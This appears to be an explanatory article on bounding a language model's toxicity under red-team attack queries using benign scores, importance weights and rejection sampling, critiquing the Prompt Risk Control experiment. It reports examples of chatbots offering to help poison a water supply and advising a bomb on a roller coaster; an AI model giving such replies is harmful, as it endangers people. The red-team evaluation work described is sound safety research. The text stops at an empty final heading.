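# Bounding a language model's toxicity on adversarial queries from benign scores and unscored attack samples

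## Why a toxicity bound from benign queries does not cover attacks

Some of the text that a large language model writes in reply to queries is abusive, threatening or obscene. Developers measure this with a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that a human rater or a program gives to a single response, with higher numbers meaning more toxic. They can use a finite batch of scored responses to compute a toxicity bound, which is a ceiling on the toxicity of most responses to queries of the same kind, with a stated probability that the ceiling is correct. The mathematics behind such bounds dates from the 1950s and requires very few assumptions about the model, but the scored queries must come from the same population as the queries the model will later receive. A bound computed from ordinary customers' queries therefore does not cover attacks, because people trying to make a chatbot misbehave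 write different queries.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. It has gathered 8,000 queries of the kind it expects in normal use, run each one through the model, and scored the responses with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) studies a similar chatbot. The paper is mainly about choosing the system prompt, the instructions that precede every user's query, but it also proposes a way to bound toxicity on hostile queries whose responses nobody has scored.

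Detoxify gives a text six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Zollo and colleagues use the largest of the six as the response's score. The classifier receives only the response, not the query, so toxicity in this sense is much narrower than harm. In one example from the paper's appendix, the query is about poisoning a large water supply, and the chatbot answers that it can help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. Nothing in that reply is obscene or insulting, so Detoxify would probably give it a low score.

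Human raters are the alternative to machine scores, but they are expensive. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset in which up to ten annotators rated each of two million online comments, and they treat human ratings as the truth that machine scores only approximate. They also point out that the same score can mean different things in different settings. A sentence scored 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study. So a bound on Detoxify scores does not directly bound toxicity as people would judge it, and the company still has to decide what score is acceptable.

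### Bounding a quantile from scored queries

The distribution function F(t) is the share of responses whose toxicity score is at most t. If F(0.05) = 0.925, then 92.5% of responses score 0.05 or less. The β quantile is the smallest score t at which F(t) reaches β. For example, the median is the 50% quantile.

An average can look fine even when a minority of users get dreadful answers, which is why the bound is on a quantile. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 scored queries, requiring the 92.5% quantile of toxicity to be at most 0.05. The prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded that limit on fresh data. Its response at the 92.5% quantile advised a user who wanted to sabotage a roller coaster to put a bomb in it. The prompt that their procedure selected met the limit, and the model refused the same query under it.

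The company never observes F itself. It has 8,000 scores, from which it can compute the empirical distribution function F̂(t), the share of scores in the sample that are at most t. By luck of the draw F̂ will sit above F in some places and below it in others. The dangerous error is an F̂ that is too high, because the sample then looks cleaner than the population. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published an inequality in 1956 that limits how often this happens, and Massart found its best constant in 1990. In the one-sided form, with N scores,

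P( F̂(t) − F(t) > ε for some t ) ≤ exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, F(t) is at least F̂(t) − ε for all t simultaneously. The company can lower the whole empirical curve by ε and use the result as a lower bound on the true curve. Statisticians call this a DKW band or, after a closely related test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov band.

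A lower bound on the distribution function gives an upper bound on each quantile. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) builds its method on this fact. If the lowered curve has reached 50% at some score t, the true curve must have too, so the true median is at most t. The lowered curve reaches β where the empirical curve reaches β + ε. The company therefore sorts its N scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position N(β + ε), rounded up, as the upper bound on the β-quantile.

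With N = 8,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996. Dividing by 16,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of ε = 0.0137. The median toxicity is therefore at most the empirical 51.37% quantile, which is the 4,110th smallest of the 8,000 scores. This is only about 110 places above the sample median in the ranking. For the 92.5% quantile, the same margin gives the empirical 93.87% quantile. Halving the margin requires four times as many scores.

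The one-sided form is enough for a company that worries only about understating toxicity. The two-sided band, described in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), also guards against overstating it. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which widens the margin here to 0.0152. Massart's proof of the one-sided inequality mildly restricts the failure probability δ, so Snell and colleagues state their bound for δ up to one half. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removes this restriction, which already allowed δ = 0.05.

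The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the minimum probability, over random draws of the data, that the bound holds. If the company repeated the exercise many times with fresh sets of 8,000 queries, at least 95% of the bounds it computed would hold. The share of responses that are acceptable is a separate quantity, β. Zollo and colleagues caution that such guarantees do not extend to any individual user.

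The DKW band subtracts the same ε everywhere, which loosens the bound most in the upper tail, where F is nearly flat and a small drop in the curve can mean a much higher score. Snell and colleagues compared it with bands that tighten towards the tail. In an image-recognition task with 500 validation examples, DKW bounded the 90% quantile of the loss (a score where lower is better) at 0.287 on average, while a band based on the Berk–Jones statistic gave 0.179. The losses they then observed at that quantile were between about 0.13 and 0.15. The choice of band matters much less for a median, as in the example above.

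The band is valid for any chatbot, whatever the shape of F, as long as three conditions hold. The 8,000 queries must be independent draws from one distribution, F must refer to that same distribution, and the model must run in deployment as it did in testing, with the same instructions and the same degree of randomness in its output.

### What happens when the queries change

F depends on the users as much as on the chatbot. If p(x) is the probability that the next query is x, then

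F(t) = sum over all x of p(x) × P( score ≤ t, given query x ).

The first factor depends on who writes the queries, and the second depends on the model and the classifier. In the statistical literature, the source is the distribution that supplied the scored data, and the target is the distribution for which someone wants a guarantee. Here the source is the benign query set, which contains the kind of queries the company expects in normal use, and the target is an adversarial query set, which contains queries people wrote to draw harmful responses.

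A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that queries come in only two kinds, ordinary questions and provocations.

| Kind of query | Share of benign set | Share of adversarial set | Responses scoring 0.05 or less | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 98% | 10% | 99% | 0.102 |
| Provocation | 2% | 90% | 40% | 45 |

On the benign set, F(0.05) is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 0.978. This is far above 0.5, so the median is below 0.05, and a DKW bound from 8,000 scores will almost certainly confirm it. On the adversarial set, F(0.05) is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.459, so more than half of the responses score above 0.05. The bound is therefore false for these queries, even though the chatbot is the same and the arithmetic is correct. More benign scores would not help. Eight million of them would shrink the margin ε to 0.0004 and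 give the company an almost exact benign median, but no information about the adversarial median.

The two sets of queries in the table differ only in their mix. A provocation draws a low-scoring response 40% of the time in either set. A change in the proportions of inputs that leaves the distribution of outcomes for any given input the same is called a covariate shift. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In a standard medical example, given in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), two hospitals treat patients of different ages and backgrounds, but the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both. Treating chatbot attacks as a covariate shift assumes that a given query has the same distribution of scores whether it comes from the benign set or the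 attack set, and that assumption is contestable.

Where the assumption does hold, the benign scores can still be used to calculate the adversarial figure. The last column of the table gives the importance weight of each kind of query, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q is the probability under the target and p the probability under the source. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses the same definition. A provocation is 45 times as likely in the adversarial set as in the benign one. Multiplying each benign term by its weight gives 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.102 + 0.02 × 0.40 × 45 = 0.459, which matches the correct adversarial figure. This calculation needs no adversarial scores, because the weights depend only on the queries. But the whole correction depends on the 2% of benign queries that were provocations, about 160 out of 8,000.

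A company that does not know the weights can use a cruder correction. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, proves that an error rate guaranteed under one distribution can rise under another by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The same reasoning applies to F. If the company knew that the distance between benign and adversarial queries was at most 0.05, it could lower its curve by a further 0.05 and bound the adversarial median by the empirical 56.37% quantile. In the invented example the distance is 0.88, and lowering the curve by that much leaves no useful bound on the median. According to the paper, a numerical certificate needs a justified upper limit on the distance, and a small sample from deployment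 cannot provide one when the distribution is unrestricted.

### Why hostile queries need a bound of their own

A bound on toxicity over all traffic, attacks included, does not show how a model responds to attacks, because most users are not attackers. If attacks make up 1% of queries, every one of them could succeed and the share of low-toxicity responses would fall by at most one percentage point. A company could truthfully certify that 92.5% of its chatbot's responses score below 0.05 even if every attack succeeded.

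Even if attacks are a small share of queries, they can also be numerous. If 1% of 100 million daily queries are attacks, that is a million attacks a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents estimates of the probability of harmful output as a guide to deployment decisions, citing the hundreds of millions of users that models now reach. Chen and colleagues add that each harmful response, however unusual, can do significant damage to individuals or to society. Attacks also pose a different kind of risk, because people can share and reuse a reliable way to extract abuse from the chatbot, whereas an unpleasant remark to a customer is a failure of service. A company may sensibly want separate ceilings for normal use and for attacks, with different thresholds.

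Zollo and colleagues also want to provide assurance before release. They argue that a high-probability bound on a worst-case set of queries should let the company reassure stakeholders that it has vetted the model thoroughly. The company can search its logs for attacks after release, but it has to give this assurance earlier, when there are no logs.

The company also needs a source of attack queries. For ordinary use, it can run a trial with customers or borrow queries from a similar product. Zollo and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the equivalent for attacks, since a truly adversarial distribution "would not be adversarial if it was easily anticipated". The idea is that an attacker looks for whatever the developer has missed. If the developer can write down a set of attacks in advance, it can also test against them and patch the model, after which a determined attacker tries something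 else. This argument rests on the meaning of "adversarial" rather than on data, and it depends heavily on the qualifier "easily". It is persuasive about attackers who adapt, but less so about the many who copy a known trick. It appears only in the longer version of the paper. In the conference version, Zollo and colleagues just suppose that a company wants a bound for a worst-case distribution of problematic queries that have no scores.

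Nobody can sample the adversarial distribution directly, so developers use red teaming instead. They enlist people to write a wide variety of queries meant to elicit harmful or objectionable content. These queries stand in for the adversarial distribution, so any guarantee applies to queries like them, which may differ from those that real attackers send.

A red-team collection gives the company the text of the attacks, but not necessarily toxicity scores for the chatbot's responses to them, and the DKW band cannot be computed without scores. Zollo and colleagues give two reasons the scores may be missing. If human annotators scored the benign responses, scoring the attack responses to the same standard means paying annotators again. The queries may also be too objectionable to show to annotators or other models. Both reasons apply more to human raters than to an automatic classifier like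 Detoxify, which is cheap to run and takes only the response as input.

The company has 8,000 scored benign queries and a set of unscored attacks, and it wants an upper bound on toxicity for the attacks. It can reweight the benign scores, using the text of the attacks to estimate importance weights, as Zollo and colleagues propose. It can overcome its reluctance to run the chatbot on a sample of the attacks, score the responses and apply the ordinary quantile bound to those scores. Or it can do without an attack sample and look for a guarantee that holds for a whole range of possible query distributions.

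## Transferring benign scores with unscored attack queries

Some ordinary customers are rude to a chatbot or ask it for things it should refuse, so a large benign query set will usually contain some queries much like those a red team would write. The company has already scored the chatbot's responses to these queries, and it can use the text of an unscored attack sample to learn how often attackers would send each kind. Zollo and colleagues use the attack sample to decide which benign scores should count for more.

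The chatbot never has to respond to an attack, so no annotator has to read such a response. The company can also estimate the importance weights once and reuse them for each new system prompt, model version or scoring rule, as long as it scores the benign responses each time.

The method suits some problems outside security even better. In an example that Zollo and colleagues give, a hospital wants a language model to summarise its doctors' notes. It has older notes from another hospital, with summaries written by people, and its own recent notes without summaries. The mix of diagnoses changes with the season, from flu to heat exhaustion, but a good summary of a given note stays the same. Doctors would have to spend time writing new reference summaries, while the new notes are already on file.

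Although the guarantee uses no attack scores, it holds for a finite sample and any chatbot, and it covers the whole distribution function at once, as the ordinary DKW band does. However, part of the permitted failure probability has to be set aside for estimating the weights, and the bound is looser than one from the same number of scored attacks.

### Estimating the weights

The company cannot find the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) by counting, because almost every query text occurs only once. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart instead. The classifier takes an embedding of the query, a list of numbers that represents the text, and returns g(x), the probability that the query came from the benign set. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, Bayes' rule gives g(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) for an ideal classifier, and so

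w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1.

A query gets a weight of 0.25 if the classifier assigns it an 80% probability of being benign, and a weight of 4 if that probability is 20%.

Real classifiers overfit their training data, so these estimates can be quite inaccurate. The construction in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, which Zollo and colleagues adopt, uses them only to group queries with similar estimated weights into K bins. It then counts how many fresh benign and attack queries fall into each bin. If a bin holds 20% of the benign queries and 80% of the attacks, its average weight is about 4, even if the classifier estimated 3 or 6.

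The two shares are themselves estimates from finite samples. The construction puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around each, which is an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Its upper limit is the smallest proportion at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have at most a chosen small probability δ′. The lower limit mirrors this. Write p⁻ and p⁺ for the limits on a bin's benign share, and q⁻ and q⁺ for those on its adversarial share. Every query x in the bin then gets the same interval:

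(q⁻ − E) / (p⁺ + E) ≤ w(x) ≤ (q⁺ + E) / (p⁻ − E).

If either subtraction gives a negative number, zero replaces it. A bin with hardly any benign queries can therefore have an infinite upper limit.

The smoothness constant E allows for differences between queries in the same bin. Let v be the bin's volume in the space of embeddings. If benign queries were spread evenly through the bin, v × p(x) would equal the bin's benign share at every point. The construction assumes that v × p(x) is always within E of that share, and that v × q(x) is always within E of the adversarial share. Dividing one product by the other cancels the unknown volume and gives the interval above.

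The paper sets δ′ = δ_w/(2K) and concludes that all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ_w. But under its own definitions, each bin needs four one-sided limits, each of which can fail with probability δ′, so the total failure probability can reach 2δ_w. Setting δ′ = δ_w/(4K) fixes this and widens the intervals by about a tenth.

A better estimator could not remove the need for something like E. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) studied methods that output a set of plausible outcomes and guarantee, from a finite sample, that the set usually contains the true one. They proved that such sets are nearly useless if the inputs are continuous and the covariate shift is completely unknown. A quantile bound on toxicity defines a set of this kind, made up of the scores from 0 to the bound. For a 92.5% quantile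 at 95% confidence, their result implies that the bound would be practically at the top of the scale at least 87.5% of the time, even for a chatbot that is almost never toxic. For a median, it would be there at least 45% of the time. The intuition is that when no two queries are identical, one query's weight is evidence about another's only if someone assumes that nearby queries have similar weights.

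Assuming a ceiling on the weights is not enough either. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) considered a system that must answer at least a set share of queries while keeping the error rate of its answers below a limit. They proved that a procedure given only a ceiling on the weights cannot match one given the weights themselves, however much data it has. A guarantee becomes possible again if the bins are fixed in advance and the weight is constant within each bin. This is equivalent to assuming that E is zero when it really is.

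### Turning benign queries into a stand-in for attacks

Each benign query now has an interval for its weight, and Zollo and colleagues use the midpoint, ŵ(x). The DKW band applies to independent scores that all count equally, so they use the weights to thin out the benign set rather than to weight the scores. They do this by rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. Let b be a number at least as large as every weight. For each benign query, the company draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the query and its score if the number is at most ŵ(x)/b.

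Suppose for a moment that the weights are exact. The probability that a random benign query is x and survives the draw is

p(x) × w(x)/b = q(x)/b.

Summing q(x)/b over all queries gives 1/b, the share of the benign set that survives. Dividing q(x)/b by this share gives q(x), so the surviving queries have the same distribution as attacks. Their scores also have the same distribution as attack scores. The random draw depends only on the query, so it doesn't change the distribution of scores for that query, and under covariate shift that distribution is the same in both sets.

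The number of survivors, N, is random, which could in principle invalidate the statistical guarantee. The proof in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* handles this by taking the benign queries in order and starting a new stage after each survivor. Every stage produces one draw from the adversarial distribution, and no two stages share data, so the survivors are independent draws given N. The company can therefore apply the DKW band, or one of the bands that tighten towards the tail, to their scores as if it had scored N attacks.

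On average, n/b of the n benign queries remain, where b is the largest weight. If b is 4, a quarter remain, and if b is 45, as in the earlier example with provocations, about one in 45 remains.

### Correcting for error in the weights

The estimated weights are not exact, so the survivors follow a distribution that only resembles the adversarial one. The paper's main novelty is a correction for this difference. Let F be the distribution function of scores under attack, F̃ the distribution function that the survivors actually follow, and M[·] a mean over the benign population. Let 1(score ≤ t) equal 1 when a response scores at most t, and 0 otherwise. Then

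F(t) = M[w × 1(score ≤ t)]

F̃(t) = M[ŵ × 1(score ≤ t)] / M[ŵ].

The first line needs no denominator because the true weights average exactly 1 over benign queries. Now let D be the mean of (ŵ − w) × 1(score ≤ t), which is the excess weight that the estimates give to low-scoring responses, and let D′ be the same quantity for responses that score above t. Substituting gives

F̃ − F = (F + D)/(1 + D + D′) − F = [(1 − F)D − F·D′] / (1 + D + D′).

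Zollo and colleagues write ε for the width of the widest weight interval. (This is a different quantity from the margin of the DKW band.) The true weight and its estimate lie in the same interval, so they differ by at most ε, and the sizes of D and D′ add up to at most ε. The numerator is then at most ε and the denominator at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 1,

F̃(t) − F(t) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) for every t.

So to get a lower bound on the distribution function under attack, the company computes a lower band for F̃ from the surviving scores and subtracts ε/(1 − ε) from it. The band fails with probability at most δ and the weight intervals with probability at most δ_w. If both are 0.05, the result holds with 90% confidence.

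The appendix prints the final formula incorrectly. It defines the lower bound as the minimum of the lowered band and zero, which can never be positive. This bound is valid, since no share of responses is negative, but it would never reach 50% or any other positive level, so every quantile bound would be 1, the top of the toxicity scale. The formula should use the maximum, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. This seems to be only a typesetting error, because the paper reports a bound far below 1 for its red-team experiment.

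The correction is also larger than it needs to be. Zollo and colleagues choose the midpoint of each interval, but their proof would hold for any point in it. A midpoint is at most ε/2 from the true weight. Putting ε/2 in place of ε in the argument above gives

(ε/2) / (1 − ε/2) = ε/(2 − ε),

which is less than half the published correction and is defined for any ε below 2. This refinement is not in the paper, and neither is the next one. The proof uses the widest interval only to limit the average size of ŵ − w over benign queries. If η is an upper limit on that average, the correction can be η/(1 − η). The difference can be large, because the widest intervals usually belong to the largest weights, and few benign queries have those.

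The proof treats the estimated weights as fixed before anyone draws the benign queries whose scores the company uses. This assumption does not quite hold if the same queries supply both the bin counts and the scores. The company can avoid the problem by splitting its benign set, with one part for the weights and the other for the scores.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two kinds of query, mild and hostile, and the company has 8,000 scored benign queries in exactly the expected proportions.

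| Kind of query | Benign set | Adversarial set | Weight | Chance of keeping | Kept | Responses scoring 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% (6,400) | 20% | 0.25 | 1 in 16 | 400 | 95% |
| Hostile | 20% (1,600) | 80% | 4 | 1 | 1,600 | 60% |

In the benign set, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88% of responses score 0.01 or less. Rejection sampling with b = 4 keeps every hostile query and one in sixteen mild queries, leaving 2,000 queries, a quarter of the original set. Of these, 20% are mild and 80% are hostile, as in the adversarial set. The share of responses scoring 0.01 or less falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%, the correct figure for attacks.

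With 2,000 scores and δ = 0.05, the DKW margin is 0.027, twice the margin with 8,000. If the company knew the weights, it could therefore state that at least 64% of responses to attacks score 0.01 or less, and so their median score is at most 0.01. A naive bound from all 8,000 scores would falsely put the share at 86% or more.

Now suppose that the company has to estimate the weights from the text of 8,000 benign queries and 8,000 attacks. It uses one bin for each of the two kinds of query, and all queries of a kind have the same weight, so E can be zero. With δ_w = 0.05 and the repaired value of δ′, the interval for the hostile weight runs from 3.73 to 4.29 and the one for the mild weight from 0.233 to 0.268. The hostile weight is known to within about 7% either way, but the published correction uses the interval's absolute width, ε = 0.56. The correction is therefore 0.56/0.44, or about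 1.28. Since a share can't exceed 1, subtracting the correction from it always gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

Other ways of handling the same uncertainty do much better on the same data. The table gives the share of attack responses that each could certify as scoring 0.01 or less, when the true share is 67%. The company sets b to the largest upper limit, 4.29, which leaves it just under 2,000 scores.

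| Allowance for error in the weights | Certified share |
|---|---|
| Correction of Zollo and colleagues, ε/(1 − ε) | 0% |
| Midpoint correction, ε/(2 − ε) | 25% |
| Benign share above 0.01, multiplied by the largest weight | 46% |
| Average-error correction, η/(1 − η) | 56% |
| Worst-case weights at the single score 0.01 | 62% |

The third and fifth rows adapt methods from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*. The third is the paper's crude baseline, which needs no rejection sampling. No kind of response can be more than b times as common under attack as in normal use, so the company takes an upper limit on the share of benign responses that score above 0.01 and multiplies it by b, which is 4.29 here.

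The fifth row is the paper's main method. The company gives every query whose response scored 0.01 or less the smallest weight its interval allows, and every other query the largest. It then runs the rejection sampling and puts a Clopper–Pearson limit on the share of accepted queries whose responses scored above 0.01. The limit is safe because true weights anywhere inside the intervals would give one at least as favourable. The original paper uses the method for sets of image labels, but the proof doesn't depend on images. To bound a quantile, the company starts with a threshold at the top of the scale and lowers it while the required share stays certified.

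A company that wants only a median should therefore prefer the worst-case method to the published correction. To certify a median of 0.01 in this example, the published correction would need about 130,000 scored benign queries and as many attacks, and the midpoint version would need about 35,000 of each. The correction of Zollo and colleagues also bounds the entire curve at once, which a company needs to limit the average toxicity of the worst 5% of responses or the inequality of scores between users. The average-error version keeps that advantage and needs far fewer queries.

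The requirement that ε be below 1 is harder to meet when weights are large. The provocations in the earlier example have a weight of 45, so an interval narrower than 1 requires knowing that weight to within about 1% either way.

### Weighting every score instead of discarding queries

Rejection sampling threw away 6,000 of the 8,000 scores in the example. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, propose keeping all of them. Their method bounds means, and it rests on the identity

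mean loss under the target = mean of w(x) × loss under the source.

To bound average toxicity under attack, the company multiplies each benign score by its query's weight and bounds the average of the products. The method can also bound a quantile, such as the median, although the paper does not present it that way. The share of responses that score above 0.01 is the mean of a loss that equals 1 when the score exceeds 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the company can show that this mean is at most one half under attack, the median score under attack is at most 0.01.

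Clopper–Pearson limits require every loss to be 0 or 1, but a weighted loss can be anything from 0 to the largest weight. Almeida and colleagues therefore use Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting test. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the mean loss is below some limit α. The losses arrive one at a time, and each multiplies the gambler's money by 1 − ν(loss − α), where earlier losses determine the stake, ν. If the true mean is above α, the money shrinks on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, if the money reaches 20 units, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the mean is no higher than α. The test adapts to the variance of the losses, and in the paper's comparison it was less conservative than two standard alternatives.

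The same approach works for rates within a subgroup. The method gives every case outside the subgroup a loss of α before weighting, so these cases count neither for nor against the claim. For example, a company could bound the toxicity rate among responses that are not refusals, a rate that a chatbot cannot improve just by refusing more often.

Almeida and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of bank account fraud. They divided the records into three groups by the customer's credit risk, treated each group in turn as the unlabelled target, and used the other two as the labelled source. A record's group depended only on its credit risk score and chance, regardless of whether it was fraudulent, so the covariate shift assumption held by construction. The task was to set a fraud detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of legitimate cases in the target group, with 95% confidence,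 while missing as little fraud as possible. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times on different subsamples of the source data.

Without a correction for the shift, the threshold was too cautious for the low-risk and medium-risk groups. For the high-risk group it was invalid, and the 95th percentile of the false alarm rate was about 10%, twice the limit. Weighting and rejection sampling both kept the rate within the limit in nearly every case, and weighting consistently missed less fraud.

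The exception was the medium-risk group, where the rate exceeded the limit by about a quarter of a percentage point. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated weights, which neither method in the experiment accounted for. They decided against the binned intervals described above because there is no theory for choosing the number of bins or E. Their experiment therefore compares weighting with discarding, using the same point estimates for both. It does not test the full method of Zollo and colleagues, which allows for weight error in advance.

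The result may not hold for a median either. Suppose the weights are known, and let μ be the share of attack responses above some score. With n benign queries, the variance of the estimate is about (bμ − bμ²)/n for rejection sampling and at most (bμ − μ²)/n, often much less, for the plain weighted average. When μ is around 5%, as in the fraud task, the squared terms hardly matter and weighting is more precise. Near a median, the squared terms do matter, and rejection sampling can be more precise. In the example with mild and hostile queries, where μ is 33%, the standard error is 0.0121 for the weighted average and 0.0105 for rejection sampling.

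Discarding data helps here because the discarded queries are all mild and carry little information about attacks. The weighted average also fluctuates with the number of hostile queries that happen to be in the benign sample. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove most of that fluctuation and reduce the standard error to about 0.0099. Almeida and colleagues discuss a bound of this type, but it requires knowing the mean squared weight. They acknowledge that rejection sampling may do better in individual cases, and suggest choosing the better method automatically as future research.

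Weighting also depends on the ceiling b, because the betting test rescales every loss by it. When Almeida and colleagues multiplied their estimate of the ceiling by factors of up to three, the method became steadily more conservative. Cutting off the largest weights would lower the ceiling, but according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this generally biases the estimate of the target risk. For toxicity, the estimate would probably be too low, since the largest weights belong to the queries most typical of attacks.

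Later methods have not eliminated the problem of unknown weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves a finite-sample result for weighted losses, but a guarantee with estimated weights would still need separate control of the estimation error. In *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating the weights directly, which they say can be prohibitively hard for high-dimensional data such as images. Their guarantee holds on average over new cases and draws of the data, so it does not give a company a stated confidence in the particular bound it has computed.

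Liu and colleagues measured how much allowing for error in the weights can reduce the number of certificates their procedure issues. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 when given the exact weights, and in 8 settings when it had to estimate the weights within fixed bins and allow for the error. None of the certificates was false.

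## What the red-team experiment showed, and which quantiles can be bounded

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on one chatbot, built on Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2022. They used 40,000 benign queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH) dataset and 38,961 attack queries from Anthropic's Red Team dataset. The chatbot had a single system prompt, chosen beforehand, and generated text without random sampling, so each query had exactly one response. The toxicity of a response was the highest of its six Detoxify scores.

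The classifier that tells the two sets apart is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 8,000 queries, about a tenth of the data. The method then sorted queries into five bins, with the smoothness constant E set to 0.00001. For a bin that holds a fifth of the benign queries, this assumes that their density is constant across the bin to within one part in 20,000. Zollo and colleagues do not test that assumption. They set both failure probabilities, δ and δ_w, to 0.05 and state 90% confidence, but because of the error in the published interval formula, the proof supports only 85%.

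| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Naive bound, from HH scores as they stand | 0.00078 |
| Shifted bound, corrected for the change to Red Team queries | 0.01541 |
| Measured value on held-out Red Team queries | 0.00083 |

The naive bound was too low by 0.00005, or about 6% of the measured median. The shifted bound held, but it was about 18.6 times the measured median.

### Why the valid bound was so loose

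The bound on the median is a quantile above 50%. The gap is the DKW margin plus ε/(1 − ε), which corrects for weight error. Here ε is the width of the widest weight interval. With 8,000 survivors, the bound would be at about the 62% quantile for an ε of 0.1, 76% for 0.2, and 94% for 0.3.

Zollo and colleagues report neither ε nor the number of survivors, but their settings narrow the possibilities. If the code follows the published formula, ε must have been below one third, because otherwise the bound would have been 1. It was also probably above 0.1. If the queries were split evenly, at most about 36,000 of each kind remained after some were used for the classifier. Even if attacks had been distributed exactly like benign queries, with a fifth of each set in every bin and every true weight equal to 1, the intervals would have been about 0.11 wide. So the reported bound on the median was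 probably the 62% quantile of the surviving scores or higher.

The upper limit on ε also constrains the bin weights, because with samples of this size a bin can have an interval narrower than a third only if its weight is below about 6. The classifier therefore can't have found any large group of queries that was, say, 20 times as common among the attacks as in the HH data. One likely reason is that the HH data also contain hostile queries, such as the one about sabotaging a roller coaster.

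### What one comparison can show

The median toxicity score was only slightly higher on the Red Team data, which Zollo and colleagues describe as high-loss examples, than on the benign HH data. Under attack it was 0.00083, on a scale that runs to 1. The naive bound ranks less than one percentage point above the middle of the HH scores, so the benign median was at or just below 0.00078. Zollo and colleagues report no margin of error for the measured 0.00083, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is noise.

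This small change probably reflects both the model and the scoring. Most of the chatbot's replies in both sets must have scored close to zero because their tone was bland, even when they were as harmful as the offer to help poison a water supply. The experiment therefore tested the correction in a case where very little was needed.

Zollo and colleagues concede that the bound is not very tight, but point out that it can still guarantee a low median. If the company's limit were 0.025, for instance, the chatbot would pass. This is a fair point, since a company with a fixed limit only needs to know whether the median is above or below it. But the naive bound would also have passed the chatbot at that limit. It wrongly passes the chatbot only if the limit is between 0.00078 and 0.00083, whereas the shifted bound wrongly fails it whenever the limit is between 0.00083 and 0.01541. The argument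 for the shifted bound has to be that nobody knows in advance how far the median will move. That is a good argument, but this experiment does not illustrate it well.

A single comparison also can't verify a 90% guarantee, because a method whose bounds held only half the time would pass one trial half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a bound holds at least 90% of the time takes 29 independent trials without a failure. Repetition is common in this field. In the same paper, Zollo and colleagues repeated their code-generation experiment 100 times on random samples of 500 examples, and Snell and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each of their experiments. But repeating the red-team experiment would have helped less than usual, because a bound this loose would probably hold even if some of its assumptions were wrong.

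The check also required the attack scores that the method is meant to do without. To measure the median, Zollo and colleagues ran the chatbot on Red Team queries and scored the responses. This is the normal way to test such a method, and it was easy here because the scorer was an automatic classifier. A company without attack scores could not have discovered that its bound was 18.6 times too high.

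### Whether the median is worth bounding

A guarantee about the median allows half of all responses to be as toxic as possible, so a chatbot that receives a million attacks a day could give 500,000 responses that score 1 and still meet it. For ordinary use, Zollo and colleagues set a much stricter requirement, that 92.5% of responses score at most 0.05. They report no quantile above the median for the Red Team data, although the two sets are most likely to differ there.

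Chen and colleagues argue that quantiles often understate tail risk because they ignore any scores beyond them. For example, two chatbots can have the same 95% quantile even if the worst 5% of responses are mildly rude from one and vicious from the other. Chen and colleagues prefer the average score of the worst responses, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that the average of the worst toxicity scores can be controlled when the queries do not change. They drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings, and had Llama 2 7B write 40 continuations of each. The original Detoxify stood in for human raters, and a version retrained on a biased sample stood in for an imperfect automatic scorer. The procedure used 60% of the prompts to choose a cut-off on the imperfect score, and the system kept generating until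 a response fell below it. On the remaining prompts, the average of the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of scores stayed within the chosen limit. The scores had a long tail, and a median is least informative in that case. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee may not hold when the prompts change, and suggest reweighting as a possible extension.

### How far up the distribution the published bound can reach

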